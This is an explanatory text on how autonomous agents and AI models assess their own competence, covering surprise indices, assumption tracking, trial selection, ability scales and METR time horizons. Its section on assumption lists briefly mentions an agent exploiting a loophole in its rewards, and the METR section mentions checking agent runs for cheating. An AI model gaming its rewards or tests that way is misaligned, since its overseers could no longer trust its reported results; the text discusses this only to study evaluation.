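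Suppose the model gives the truck a 0.7 chance of reaching the junction that the planner chose, and the truck got there in 55 of 100 logged moves. If the model were right, the chance of 55 or fewer successes would be about one in a thousand, so an evaluator would have good reason to reject it. With only ten moves, a correct model would produce five or fewer successes 15 per cent of the time. With 100,000 moves, the test would reject the model even if the true rate were 0.69, a difference that would hardly change the route. The competency standard for this indicator therefore needs a maximum tolerable error as well as a significance level.

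A model can also have the right overall rate but be wrong about a situation that matters. The truck might reach its chosen junction 70 per cent of the time across the city but almost never at one flooded bridge. A more detailed model could represent the bridge separately, but Israelsen and colleagues point out that planning with such a model may require more simulations, so solver quality can fall as model validity rises.

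Statisticians have established tests for models that list every transition probability. But many agents' transition models exist only inside a simulator or a neural network. Israelsen and colleagues describe a general goodness-of-fit test for these models as an open problem.

### Before the first run

A truck on a new road network has no logs to test its model against. Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the model has the properties that safe and efficient planning requires. For example, formal verification could establish that from every junction in the model, the truck can reach the customer, or escape the gang, with at least a minimum probability. If the map showed a one-way street running in the wrong direction, the model might fail this check before the truck had moved.

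They also suggest measuring the gap between simulation and reality. The bakery could simulate roads where the truck has already driven and compare the results with the records. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the simulator on the new roads, but a small one would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the new roads may differ in the respects that the simulator gets wrong. No check of this kind would detect the new motorcycles, because the model is internally sound but contains one false number, which only observation can correct.

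### The surprise index

Once the truck is moving, the agent can compare each observation with its prediction. The surprise index measures how far down the model's own ranking of possibilities an observation falls. It is the total probability of all the outcomes that the model considers less likely than the observed one:

SI(observed) = Σ P(e), over outcomes e with P(e) < P(observed)

The name is slightly misleading, since a low value means a large surprise. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the gang's next move:

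| Gang's move | Probability | Surprise index | Index if the observed move counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Goes north | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Goes east | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Goes south | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The last column is closer to a p-value, which includes the probability of the observed result itself. The difference matters when there are only a few possible outcomes. With an alarm threshold of 0.05, the index as defined would raise the alarm when the gang went east or south, which happens 19 per cent of the time even if the model is perfect. Counting the observed move reduces this false alarm rate to 4 per cent. For continuous quantities such as time or position, the two versions are the same.

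For a long time the index was hard to use on whole sequences of observations, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derived an exact formula for Gaussian predictions:

ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

SI = 1 − F(ε)

Here *y* is the list of measurements, μ the list of predicted values, and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the predicted spread of each measurement and the correlations between them. *F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. For a single measurement, ε is the squared number of standard deviations between observation and prediction. If the model predicts that the truck will reach the bridge after 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5, arriving after 65 seconds gives an index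 of 0.32 and after 70 seconds 0.046. If the truck is two standard deviations late at both the bridge and the next junction, and the two errors are independent, ε is 8 and the index for the pair is 0.018, so the second late arrival adds to the evidence against the model.

Ratheesh and colleagues simulated a spacecraft on its reference path with five levels of sensor noise, from half to twice the variance assumed in the model, and ran 100 simulations at each level. The index fell towards 0 when there was more noise than assumed and rose towards 1 when there was less. When the noise matched, the index averaged 0.5, as expected, because under a correct model every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An index that stays close to 1 therefore also indicates a wrong model, one that overstates the agent's uncertainty. An alarm that responds only to low values would not detect this, and the agent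 might keep reporting low confidence in deliveries it could easily make.

They then tested a learned policy that keeps a spacecraft in an unstable orbit with 15 small corrections per revolution. They ran three sets of 100 simulations, with the starting positions spread as widely as in training in the first set, three times as widely in the second and five times as widely in the third. The index averaged about 0.5 while the spacecraft kept to its orbit and dropped when it drifted away, which happened earlier with larger starting errors. But a drop did not show whether the policy, the sensors or the thrusters were at fault. The calculation also requires a lot of computation over long periods, because it inverts a matrix covering every pair of measurements.

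### Reassessing after a surprise

A surprising observation shows that a prediction was off, but a supervisor needs to know whether the delivery will still succeed. Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA) uses the surprise index to decide when to recompute the outcome score. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) presents the algorithm, which takes as inputs a world model, a task, a threshold for each outcome of interest and a surprise threshold, δ.

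1. Simulate the task from the starting state, and store the predicted distribution of states for every time step.
2. Compute the outcome score from those predictions and report it.
3. Start the task. At each time step, observe the actual state.
4. Retrieve the stored prediction for that step.
5. Compute the surprise index separately for each monitored quantity, and take the lowest value.
6. If that value is at or below δ, simulate the rest of the task from the current state, replace the stored predictions, recompute the outcome score and report it.
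7. Otherwise, carry on to the next step.

These steps don't correct the agent's model. If the surprise was a new obstacle and the agent adds it to its map, the recomputed score will take it into account. If the surprise came from faster motorcycles and the agent keeps the old speed in its model, the new score will be computed from the right position but with the same wrong speed.

Conlon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated delivery task in a 50-by-50 grid, where the agent had to carry cargo to any one of three goals. Craters damaged the agent, and hitting enough of them ended the run. Dust zones, usually near craters, made its movements less predictable. The agent could detect both within ten squares and monitored how many of each were in view, with δ set at 0.05. The agent's map stayed correct in static terrain, but in changing terrain the obstacles moved at time step 10 and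 the map was not updated.

Each condition had 100 delivery attempts. One agent chose its goal at random, one assessed itself once at the start and chose the goal with the highest outcome score, and one used ET-GOA and could switch goals after a reassessment. In static terrain, the two agents that used outcome scores made significantly more deliveries than the random one and did not differ from each other. In changing terrain, the ET-GOA agent made significantly more deliveries than either of the others (p < 0.0001 against the agent that assessed itself only once).

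This is good evidence that an outdated score reduces deliveries, but weaker evidence for using surprise to trigger reassessment. No agent in the comparison reassessed itself at fixed intervals, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reassessing at the right moments.

In a second test, the agent had a single goal while the terrain went from easy to hard and back, or from hard to easy and back. The researchers added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30 and ran 100 episodes of each sequence. Reported confidence differed significantly between the two sequences at the start and after each change, so the algorithm responded to improvements as well as to new dangers. This response is useful to a supervisor who has taken control and needs to decide when to hand it back. The researchers did not check in this test whether the reported levels matched the actual success rates.

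### The cost of false triggers

If the index behaves like a p-value, each check has a 5 per cent chance of falling below 0.05 even when the model is perfect. With two independent checks per step over 50 steps, the chance of at least one false trigger is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. On average, about five of the 50 steps would trigger an unnecessary reassessment. The simulated deliveries may have had far fewer false triggers, because an agent with a correct map can predict fairly precisely how many craters it will see. A truck with noisy sensors would have a false-trigger rate closer to the calculated one.

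A false trigger uses up time and the supervisor's attention, but it does not make the report wrong, because the agent recomputes its score from its current position. The follow-up study, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), measured computing time for a wheeled robot that used a detailed simulator as its world model. A surprise check took 0.003 seconds on average and a reassessment took 46.17 seconds, even with only ten rollouts. At that rate, five false triggers would take nearly four minutes. The robot's time limit was 60 seconds, which included driving time but not assessment time.

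Lowering δ reduces false triggers. To keep the chance of any false trigger over 100 independent checks to 5 per cent, δ would have to be about 0.0005. A single Gaussian reading would then have to be about 3.5 standard deviations from its expected value to trigger anything, and the agent would miss many smaller changes.

The 2024 study tested seven values of the threshold δ from 0 to 1. The simulated robot drove over rough ground after about 20 seconds and met a wall after about 40. Neither was in its original model, and the robot added them when it sensed them. Higher thresholds brought the reported scores closer to those from reassessing at every step (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but also used more of the task time (a correlation of 0.86). This measure of accuracy compares the agent's scores with more frequent scores from the same simulator, so it would not reveal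 an error in the simulator.

The researchers also had to set a minimum spread for the predictions, because ten nearly identical rollouts would have made even a small deviation look extremely surprising. In 20 runs per condition, the average index was significantly lower when the robot met unexpected rough ground or an unexpected obstacle than when its model was accurate. A real robot showed the same pattern with sandbags and a cardboard box.

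### Tracking assumptions one by one

Surprise shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more diagnostic approach, assumption-alignment tracking. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) generalised the approach and tested it on three systems.

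The designer lists the assumptions behind each of the robot's decision-making algorithms and writes a checker for each assumption. A checker is a small function that takes the robot's observations and returns how well the assumption holds. One test system was a simulated robot that had to drive to its charger using an overhead camera. Its mapping software assumed that the images were recent and not too noisy, and that the charger was the only red object. Its planner assumed that obstacles stayed still, and its controller assumed that the wheels turned at the expected speed. Other checkers tested the algorithms' outputs, for example whether the map stayed consistent from one image to the next. This simple task needed more than twenty checkers.

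Cao and colleagues accept that designers will miss some assumptions and cannot check others. For instance, they did not write a checker for the camera's position. They therefore added progress checkers, which measure quantities such as average speed and the share of the distance covered. These will detect that the robot is moving very slowly even if nobody anticipated the cause.

The readings from all the checkers form a list of numbers that describes the robot's situation at that moment. To predict the finishing time, the robot finds the moments in past runs with the most similar lists. For each of those moments, it knows how long the rest of the run really took compared with the planner's estimate at the time. This ratio, η, corrects the current estimate:

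predicted total time = time so far + η × planner's estimate of the time left

Suppose the truck has been driving for 20 minutes, the planner estimates another 10, and the deadline is 40 minutes. The five most similar past moments might look like this, with more weight on the closer matches:

| η | Weight | Predicted total | Within 40 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.30 | 31 minutes | Yes |
| 1.3 | 0.25 | 33 minutes | Yes |
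| 1.8 | 0.20 | 38 minutes | Yes |
| 2.2 | 0.15 | 42 minutes | No |
| 3.0 | 0.10 | 50 minutes | No |

The weights of the matches that meet the deadline add up to a 75 per cent chance of success. From the planner's own figure of 30 minutes, the delivery would have looked easy.

In the charger task, the researchers varied the camera noise, image distortion, wheel speed and steering bias, with 41 runs in each of four mazes. The robot took longer when the checkers registered more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. The result supports the basic idea, though the researchers chose disturbances the checkers were meant to detect.

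The second system directly tested planning with a wrong model. A simulated robot used value iteration to plan for a maze that differed from the real one in, for example, its walls, rewards or transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues trained the predictor on runs with at most one such error and tested it on runs with two. The third system was a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds, sometimes with altered camera settings. In all three systems, the method predicted clearly lower chances of success for runs that later failed, starting early in the task.

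### Assessing the assessment

A prediction from past runs is only as good as the match between those runs and the present one. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second-level assessment, which estimates the probability that the original prediction of success or failure is correct. It uses four quantities:

- the average distance to the most similar past moments
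- the probability that the original assessment gave to its own prediction
- the time used so far as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task already completed

They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on these quantities. They compared it with Platt calibration and isotonic regression, two standard ways of correcting probabilities. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

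| Method | Discrimination: charger task | Discrimination: robot arm | Calibration error: charger task | Calibration error: robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assessment | 0.916 | 0.774 | 9.2% | 24.4% |
| Original, with extra training data | 0.985 | 0.886 | 3.9% | 17.1% |
| Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.774 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.918 | 0.774 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.7% | 2.6% |

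The robot arm's original assessment was badly calibrated, with an average error of 24 percentage points, and any of the three corrections nearly removed that error. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich also conclude that, for the arm, the second-level assessment discriminates much better than the original one. But the original assessment is scored on how well it separates successful runs from failures, and the second-level one on how well it separates correct predictions from mistaken ones. To compare them fairly, the researchers would have to convert the second-level result into a chance of success. For example, if the original assessment predicts success and the second-level assessment gives that prediction a 20 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of success is 20 per cent.

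The sample sizes also overstate the amount of independent data. The robot arm data contained 13,844 samples, but each sample is one moment in a run, and neighbouring moments are very alike. The paper does not state that the researchers kept whole runs together when they split the samples into training and test sets. If they did not, the figures are probably too favourable.

The main limitation for a dispatcher is that two of the four quantities measure progress, so they provide no information before departure. With only the other two, discrimination fell to 0.781 for the charger task and 0.759 for the arm. The second-level assessment therefore seems better suited to deciding whether to let a run continue than whether to start it.

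### Is a list of assumptions worth having?

Israelsen and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every assumption. They also object that an agent can go wrong even when every assumption holds. For instance, it may find a loophole in its rewards and collect points in a way the designer never intended, while every sensor and motor works as expected.

No list of assumptions will be complete, but the surprise index has a similar limit, because someone has to choose which quantities it monitors. If an agent tracks only craters and dust, the index won't register a low battery. A broken assumption doesn't determine the result, so assumption tracking uses past runs to estimate how much the violations matter. If the robot usually succeeds despite a noisy camera, its predicted chance of success will stay high.

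The best reason to use a list is that it shows what failed. A dispatcher who learns only that the truck's confidence has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3 can do nothing but cancel the run, but if the list also shows that the camera images are noisy, the dispatcher can have someone clean the lens. However, someone has to write the checkers and, less obviously, collect the past runs. To learn how a faulty camera affects delivery times, the bakery has to make deliveries with faulty cameras, or simulate them and depend on a model again.

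An agent could use both approaches. Cao and colleagues suggest using measures of machine self-confidence as additional progress checkers. A low surprise index would then show that the model no longer fits, and the assumption checkers would show where to look first.

### Alignment with user intent

An agent's model can predict the roads and the gang perfectly and still misrepresent the task the user wants done. FaMSeC checks for this with an indicator called alignment with user intent, which has two parts. Coverage is whether the task model contains everything that matters to the user, and correctness is whether it ranks outcomes as the user would.

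The delivery example fails on correctness. Even under the original rewards, a quick robbery (−1300 after three steps) scores higher than a slow but safe delivery (−1400 after 24 steps). Hardly any bakery owner would agree with that ranking, and an engineer could find the problem by showing the owner both runs and asking which is better.

Evaluators can already measure correctness, for example by asking the owner to compare 20 pairs of runs and counting how often the model's ranking agrees. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that researchers could also adapt inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Evaluators could then compare the agent's rewards with the inferred ones. But different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so the inferred rewards may not be the owner's real ones. A count of agreements can also mislead, because a model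 that agrees on 19 pairs out of 20 may be wrong about the only pair that involves a robbery.

Coverage is much harder to check. Suppose the owner cares about crushed doughnuts, but the model records only the positions of the truck and the gang. A smooth road and a potholed one of the same length are identical in the model, so no choice of rewards for those positions can make the truck prefer the smooth one in general. The pairwise test might not reveal this if the owner sees only what the model records, such as the route and the time.

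Israelsen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no technique for determining whether a model can express the user's goals, or whether it represents all of them. They set out some properties that a measure of this coverage would need. Adding a relevant variable, such as road surface, should raise the score, and removing one should lower it. Two models that describe the same task in different terms, for example with numbered junctions instead of map coordinates, should score the same. They also speculated that language models could help by questioning users about their goals, and that neural networks could help compare task models.

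Until such a measure exists, an evaluator can look for omissions by hand. One way is to find two recorded deliveries that the model scores equally and show the owner the full recordings, including the state of the doughnuts on arrival. If the owner strongly prefers one, something is missing from the model. This only works for factors that differed between the recorded deliveries, so if every delivery so far has been on smooth roads, the owner will have no reason to mention potholes.

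## Using past performance to predict results on new tasks

Suppose the doughnut truck has made 20 deliveries and all 20 succeeded. This looks like strong evidence, but a truck that fails one run in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of producing the same record. To find out how unreliable the truck could be, an evaluator can look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance. For *n* runs without a failure, that rate is:

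p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, *p* is about 14 per cent, so the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 14 per cent, but not that it is below 10 per cent. Getting the limit under 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs with one failure.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and took place in the conditions the evaluator cares about, but most evaluators care about many conditions. A household robot with 10 tasks, 5 levels of lighting and 4 types of object has 200 combinations to test, so 20 runs of each would take 4,000 runs. The evaluator would still know little about any one combination. A robot that failed in 5 per cent of runs in every combination would complete all 20 runs without failing in about 72 of the 200 combinations. If the robot never failed, the upper limit on its failure rate in each combination would be 14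 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 34 per cent if the evaluator wanted 95 per cent confidence in all 200 limits at once.

Real evaluations are much smaller than this. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, report that researchers usually test a general-purpose robot policy fewer than 15 times per task, with only a few changes of conditions. Even after 15 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. *X2Real* (2026), which presents a simulation benchmark for such policies, notes that the supply of robots and test spaces limits real trials, while developers have many versions of each policy to compare. Simulation helps, but its results depend on the simulator. Evaluators therefore have to use results from tested cases to predict results on untested ones, which requires a way to decide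 which cases are similar.

### Past performance in FaMSeC

FaMSeC's past-performance indicator is meant to use results from earlier runs, both the agent's own and those of other agents, to predict performance on new tasks. Israelsen and colleagues describe two simple cases in which the indicator should be low. The first is when the truck attempts a task for the first time. Even if the agent's version of the task perfectly matches the supervisor's wishes, no experience yet confirms what the truck can do. The second is when the truck has done badly on the same road network before.

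Model validity and solver quality assess the agent's model and its planning separately. A record of real deliveries reflects both, along with anything the designers left out. Suppose high fuel prices lead the gang to give up a chase after a fixed number of steps, or to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's model doesn't include these tactics, so no rollout will show them. But the truck may have met them while delivering something else, or another company's trucks may have. The agent could then adjust its confidence without waiting for an engineer to rebuild the model.

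Israelsen and colleagues suggest that past performance could also sometimes take precedence over model validity or solver quality, since both rely more on a model's predictions. An agent might also learn from the gaps between the indicator values it expected and those it later computed. If outcome scores on large networks were repeatedly lower than expected, the agent could expect the same on the next one.

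They don't give a formula for any of this. They explain this partly by noting that solving a task and simulating the result produce numbers that an evaluator can readily compare with a standard, whereas the earlier choices about how to model the task depend on people's intentions and judgement. Combining two records is also difficult. If the truck has succeeded in 190 of 200 deliveries on its old network and 9 of 12 on a new one, the evaluator has to decide how much an old delivery should count.

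| Weight of each old delivery | Old deliveries count as | Estimated success rate on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 runs | 75% |
| 0.1 | 20 runs | 88% |
| 1 | 200 runs | 94% |

The answer depends largely on the weight, which expresses how similar the two networks are. The evaluator could check the weight only by running more deliveries on the new network, which they were trying to avoid. The surrogate for a trusted solver and the nearest-neighbour predictions from assumption checks also depend on a judgement of similarity, but each covers variations on one kind of task. FaMSeC's indicator would need a similarity measure that also works between different tasks and between different agents.

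A record can also mislead because of how its tasks were chosen. If the dispatcher sends the truck out only on nights that look safe, the record will contain few bad nights, and the success rate will reflect both the truck's ability and the dispatcher's caution. A new dispatcher who relied on that rate and sent the truck out every night would see more failures, even though neither the truck nor the roads had changed.

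### Learning how much autonomy to use

The competence-aware systems that Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and others introduced in 2020 do learn from experience, though they answer a narrower question: how much autonomy to use in each situation. For the truck, there might be four levels:

- A remote driver takes over.
- The truck proposes an action and waits for approval.
- The truck acts while a person watches and can override it.
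- The truck acts alone.

When planning, the agent considers the demands of the journey, the demands on the person's time, and an estimate of how the person will respond in each situation. It starts cautiously. If the person approves nearly every proposal at quiet junctions, the agent tries the next level of autonomy there. If the person often overrides it at the flooded bridge, the agent goes back to asking. Basich and colleagues define the agent's competence as the level of autonomy that would be best if the agent knew exactly how the person would respond. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent's choices approach that level as it gathers feedback.

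This is useful during a delivery because the truck asks for help where people have had to help before. But the result is a set of permissions for situations within one task. A dispatcher could learn from it that the truck will ask for approval at the bridge, but not how often it will arrive on time or how well it would perform in another city.

The definition also depends on the person giving the feedback. A careless overseer who approves dangerous turns would train the truck to make them alone, and a nervous one would keep it requesting help at junctions it can handle. This dependence is partly intended if the aim is to divide work between a truck and a particular overseer. A regulator assessing the truck's safety would also need evidence about outcomes.

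### Choosing which trials to run

If an evaluator can run only 100 trials, it makes sense to choose the most informative ones. Liao and colleagues tested this idea on a robot arm controlled by π₀, a general-purpose model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. After some extra training, the arm had to lift a blue block, set a cup upright, or take the lid off a pot and put a green block inside. The researchers varied the position of the object, the height of the table and the position of one camera. After they excluded arrangements that the arm could not reach or in which objects overlapped, 2,331 cases remained. They ran every case once, at about a minute each, which took roughly 39 hours and gave them an almost complete set of results to check predictions against.

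They then used the key to see how much an evaluator could have learned about each task from 100 trials. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 30 randomly chosen cases and score the robot's progress in each. In the pot task, for example, a complete failure scores 0, lifting the lid scores 2 and full success scores 6.
2. Fit a surrogate model that predicts the score in every case, with a measure of uncertainty.
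3. Choose the untested case that would add the most information.
4. Run it, refit the surrogate and repeat until the trials run out.

One of the surrogates was a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar cases have similar scores. Its measure of similarity is:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here *x* and *x′* are two cases, *xᵢ* is the value of one factor, such as table height, and σ² is the variance of the scores before any trials. Each factor has its own length scale, ℓᵢ, which the model learns from the results. A factor with a long length scale can change a lot without much effect on the score.

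Suppose the block task has scores from 0 to 2. Before any trials, the model predicts a score of 1 for every position, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The robot then scores 2 in one position. If trials contain no noise, the model now predicts 1.78 for a position half a length scale away, with a standard deviation of 0.31, and 1.02 for a position two length scales away, with a standard deviation of almost 0.5. The success raises the predictions for nearby positions, while predictions for distant ones remain about as uncertain as before. An evaluator would want a competency report to behave this way, provided the length scales are right.

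For step 3, the simplest rule is to pick the case with the greatest uncertainty, but some uncertainty comes from randomness that further trials cannot remove. Another rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is to pick cases where several versions of the surrogate are each confident but contradict each other, because a trial there can show which version is wrong. Liao and colleagues got the best overall results by combining this rule with a group of separately trained neural networks.

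Active selection usually matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. On a measure that also rewards well-judged uncertainty, it typically saved 50 to 65 trials. Its results varied less between attempts, which matters because an evaluator normally tests a robot only once. But random testing did well too, and an evaluator without a statistician could reasonably use it. Liao and colleagues suggest that the savings might be larger with more factors, but they have not yet shown this.

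The fitted surrogates also predicted scores quite accurately for object positions, a table height and a camera position that were missing from the robot's training. These conditions were new only to the robot, since the surrogate could draw trials from all of them. The new table height was also halfway between two old heights, and the new camera position was between two old positions. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator can fill gaps in a grid after sampling across it. It does not show whether the predictions would hold for a taller table than any in the trials, or for a fourth task.

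When two factors changed together, the robot's score fell by roughly the sum of the drops from changing each one alone. If this were generally true, an evaluator could do much less testing by varying tasks, lighting levels and object types separately instead of testing all 200 combinations. But the evidence comes from one robot and three factors, and exceptions are easy to imagine. A camera that works in low light and works on shiny objects may still fail on shiny objects in low light. The amount of training was a poor predictor of performance. The robot did much worse with the table at its lowest height than at its highest, although it had seen the same number of demonstrations at both.

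Because the researchers ran each case only once, the method estimates how far the robot usually gets, not how often it fails. They reported that the robot behaved consistently when they repeated a case, and treated the remaining randomness as negligible. This assumption is acceptable for finding where on the table a robot struggles. But a robot that drops the block once in 20 attempts would look perfect in most cases, so a supervisor who requires 95 per cent reliability would still need repeated runs in the conditions that matter.

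In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had applied a similar approach to many tasks and policies. Switching tasks on a real robot means rearranging objects or even changing robots, so a poor choice of trials wastes time and effort. They found that written descriptions of the tasks helped the surrogate predict which tasks would have related results. For example, a policy that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange, and the two instructions are almost identical. In tests on existing data from real robots and simulations, the method reduced the effort needed to estimate performance across many tasks.

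Comparing task descriptions comes closer to predicting results on new tasks, since an evaluator can describe a task before anyone has tried it. But similar wording does not guarantee similar difficulty. "Deliver the doughnuts" and "deliver the soup" differ by one word, but a truck that corners hard may deliver the doughnuts intact and spill the soup. Descriptions can help evaluators start choosing which trials to run, but they are weak evidence for approving a task that has had no trials.

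### Describing what a black-box agent can do

A grid of predicted scores also doesn't explain to a supervisor what an agent needs in order to succeed. In 2023, Pulkit Verma, Rushang Karia and Siddharth Srivastava presented a method that produces a readable list of an agent's capabilities. It treats the agent as a black box, meaning that the assessor can observe what it does but cannot inspect its workings. Each entry gives a capability, the conditions for using it, and its possible effects with their probabilities. One for the truck might look like this:

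| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Deliver a load to a customer |
| Conditions | The truck is at the bakery, the load is on board and the customer's road is open |
| Effect in 90% of runs | The customer has the load |
| Effect in 10% of runs | The gang has the load |

The assessor starts with a vocabulary of true-or-false conditions that the user understands. It then tests what happens when the agent attempts something from a given starting point, usually in a simulator. The assessor chooses tests that distinguish between competing descriptions of the agent. For example, if only one of two descriptions requires working sensors, the assessor has a delivery truck attempt a delivery with its sensors switched off. If the truck arrives, the assessor can discard the description that requires sensors.

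An assessor can greatly reduce testing by choosing its questions well. A capability might require a condition to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it, so ten conditions allow 59,049 possible sets of requirements. But an assessor that has found one situation where the capability works can change the conditions one at a time and identify the requirements with ten more questions. If the results are partly random, it has to repeat each question, and it can use the repeated results to estimate the probability of each outcome. Verma, Karia and Srivastava set out the circumstances in which their method is certain to reach the correct description eventually. In simulations, it learned useful descriptions from relatively few interactions. Srivastava and others later extended the approach to agents built on large general-purpose models, using tree search to design the test tasks.

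A planner can use these descriptions to predict results on some tasks that the agent has never done. If the list states the conditions and effects of loading, delivering and returning, the planner can work out whether the truck could serve two customers in one trip, and with what probability. The prediction fails if the vocabulary lacks something important. If no condition covers flooding, the assessor will attribute failures at the flooded bridge to chance. The entry might then give a 90 per cent chance of success everywhere, when the truck actually succeeds on every dry road and never gets across the flooded bridge. This is similar to the coverage problem in a task model, except that the omission is in the words available to the user.

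### Predicting success from abilities

A language model can receive almost any written request, so nobody could list all its tasks in a grid or a vocabulary of conditions. An alternative is to describe tasks by the abilities they demand. Lexin Zhou and colleagues develop this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They argue that an average benchmark score has limited power to predict whether a model will succeed on a particular question, even one from the same benchmark. Their method works as follows:

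1. Write a scoring guide for each of 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and verbal expression.
2. Have a language model rate how much of each ability a question requires.
3. Give the questions to the AI system under test, and record its successes and failures.
4. For each ability, see how success falls as the demand rises. The system's ability level is the demand at which it would succeed about half the time.
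5. Train a separate program, the assessor, to predict success on a question from its demand ratings.
6. Rate a new question in the same way and let the assessor predict the result.

The assessor also considers how hard the answer is to guess, since a system can get a quarter of four-option questions right by chance.

Suppose a model has a level of 4.5 in verbal expression and 2.5 in spatial reasoning. A bakery wants it to answer a customer's complaint, which requires level 3 in verbal expression and almost no spatial reasoning. The bakery also wants instructions for packing a van, which require level 2 in verbal expression and level 4 in spatial reasoning. These levels suggest that the model will probably write a good reply and fail at the packing plan, even if nobody has tested it on either task. A supervisor can also see why from the levels, but couldn't from a single predicted probability.

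Another advantage of the scales is that their ratings can stay the same when a new system arrives, because Zhou and colleagues base the demand levels on the content of the question. In many statistical models of test results, by contrast, a question counts as hard because few of the systems tested could answer it, so its difficulty changes when stronger systems join the comparison. Even with the scales, someone still has to run each new system on enough questions to measure its abilities.

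*Scales++* (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate each test question from 0 to 5 on 16 dimensions. It used the ratings to choose a small set of questions, so that developers can evaluate a model with less computing. This selection has the same purpose as choosing informative robot trials. One difference is that *Scales++* can choose questions by their content, without earlier results from other models.

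Zhou and colleagues report that their assessor predicted success well on new questions, including questions from tasks and benchmarks absent from its training. This is direct evidence that an assessor can predict results on unfamiliar tasks, and it is stronger than the evidence from the robot study, where the surrogate had sampled every condition. But the new benchmarks were collections of written questions. The 16 dimensions in *Scales++* include reasoning, knowledge and language, but not carrying out a long series of actions, using software tools or recovering from mistakes. An agent that answers questions about a database correctly might still delete the wrong table when working on it.

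An ability profile would also miss gaps within an ability. Vafa and colleagues' example was a program that can do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Both require quantitative reasoning and formal knowledge, and a sensible rater would put the single-variable problems at the same level or lower. The assessor would therefore wrongly predict success, as the human user would. A program may lack one of two abilities that people usually have together, so an evaluator should check the profile against a few real attempts at each new kind of task.

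### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a single measure of a task's difficulty, the time it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon is measured in the person's working time, not the time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours to complete a task of that length.

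METR measures the horizon in four steps:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean. For some tasks, METR relies on estimates instead.
2. Run the AI agent on each task six times and score the results automatically. People then check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
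4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for a stricter horizon.

The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 24 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.86. The curve then implies these limits:

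| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 35 seconds |

A supervisor with a 95 per cent standard should therefore not give this agent two-hour tasks, and perhaps not even ten-minute ones. The last two rows are rough because they depend on the part of the curve that the data constrain least. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably.

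A 50 per cent chance on the curve is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a supervisor with one recurring task, a few trial runs would be more informative than the horizon, because they could show which of these groups the task belongs to. They still wouldn't establish high reliability, since six successes in six runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

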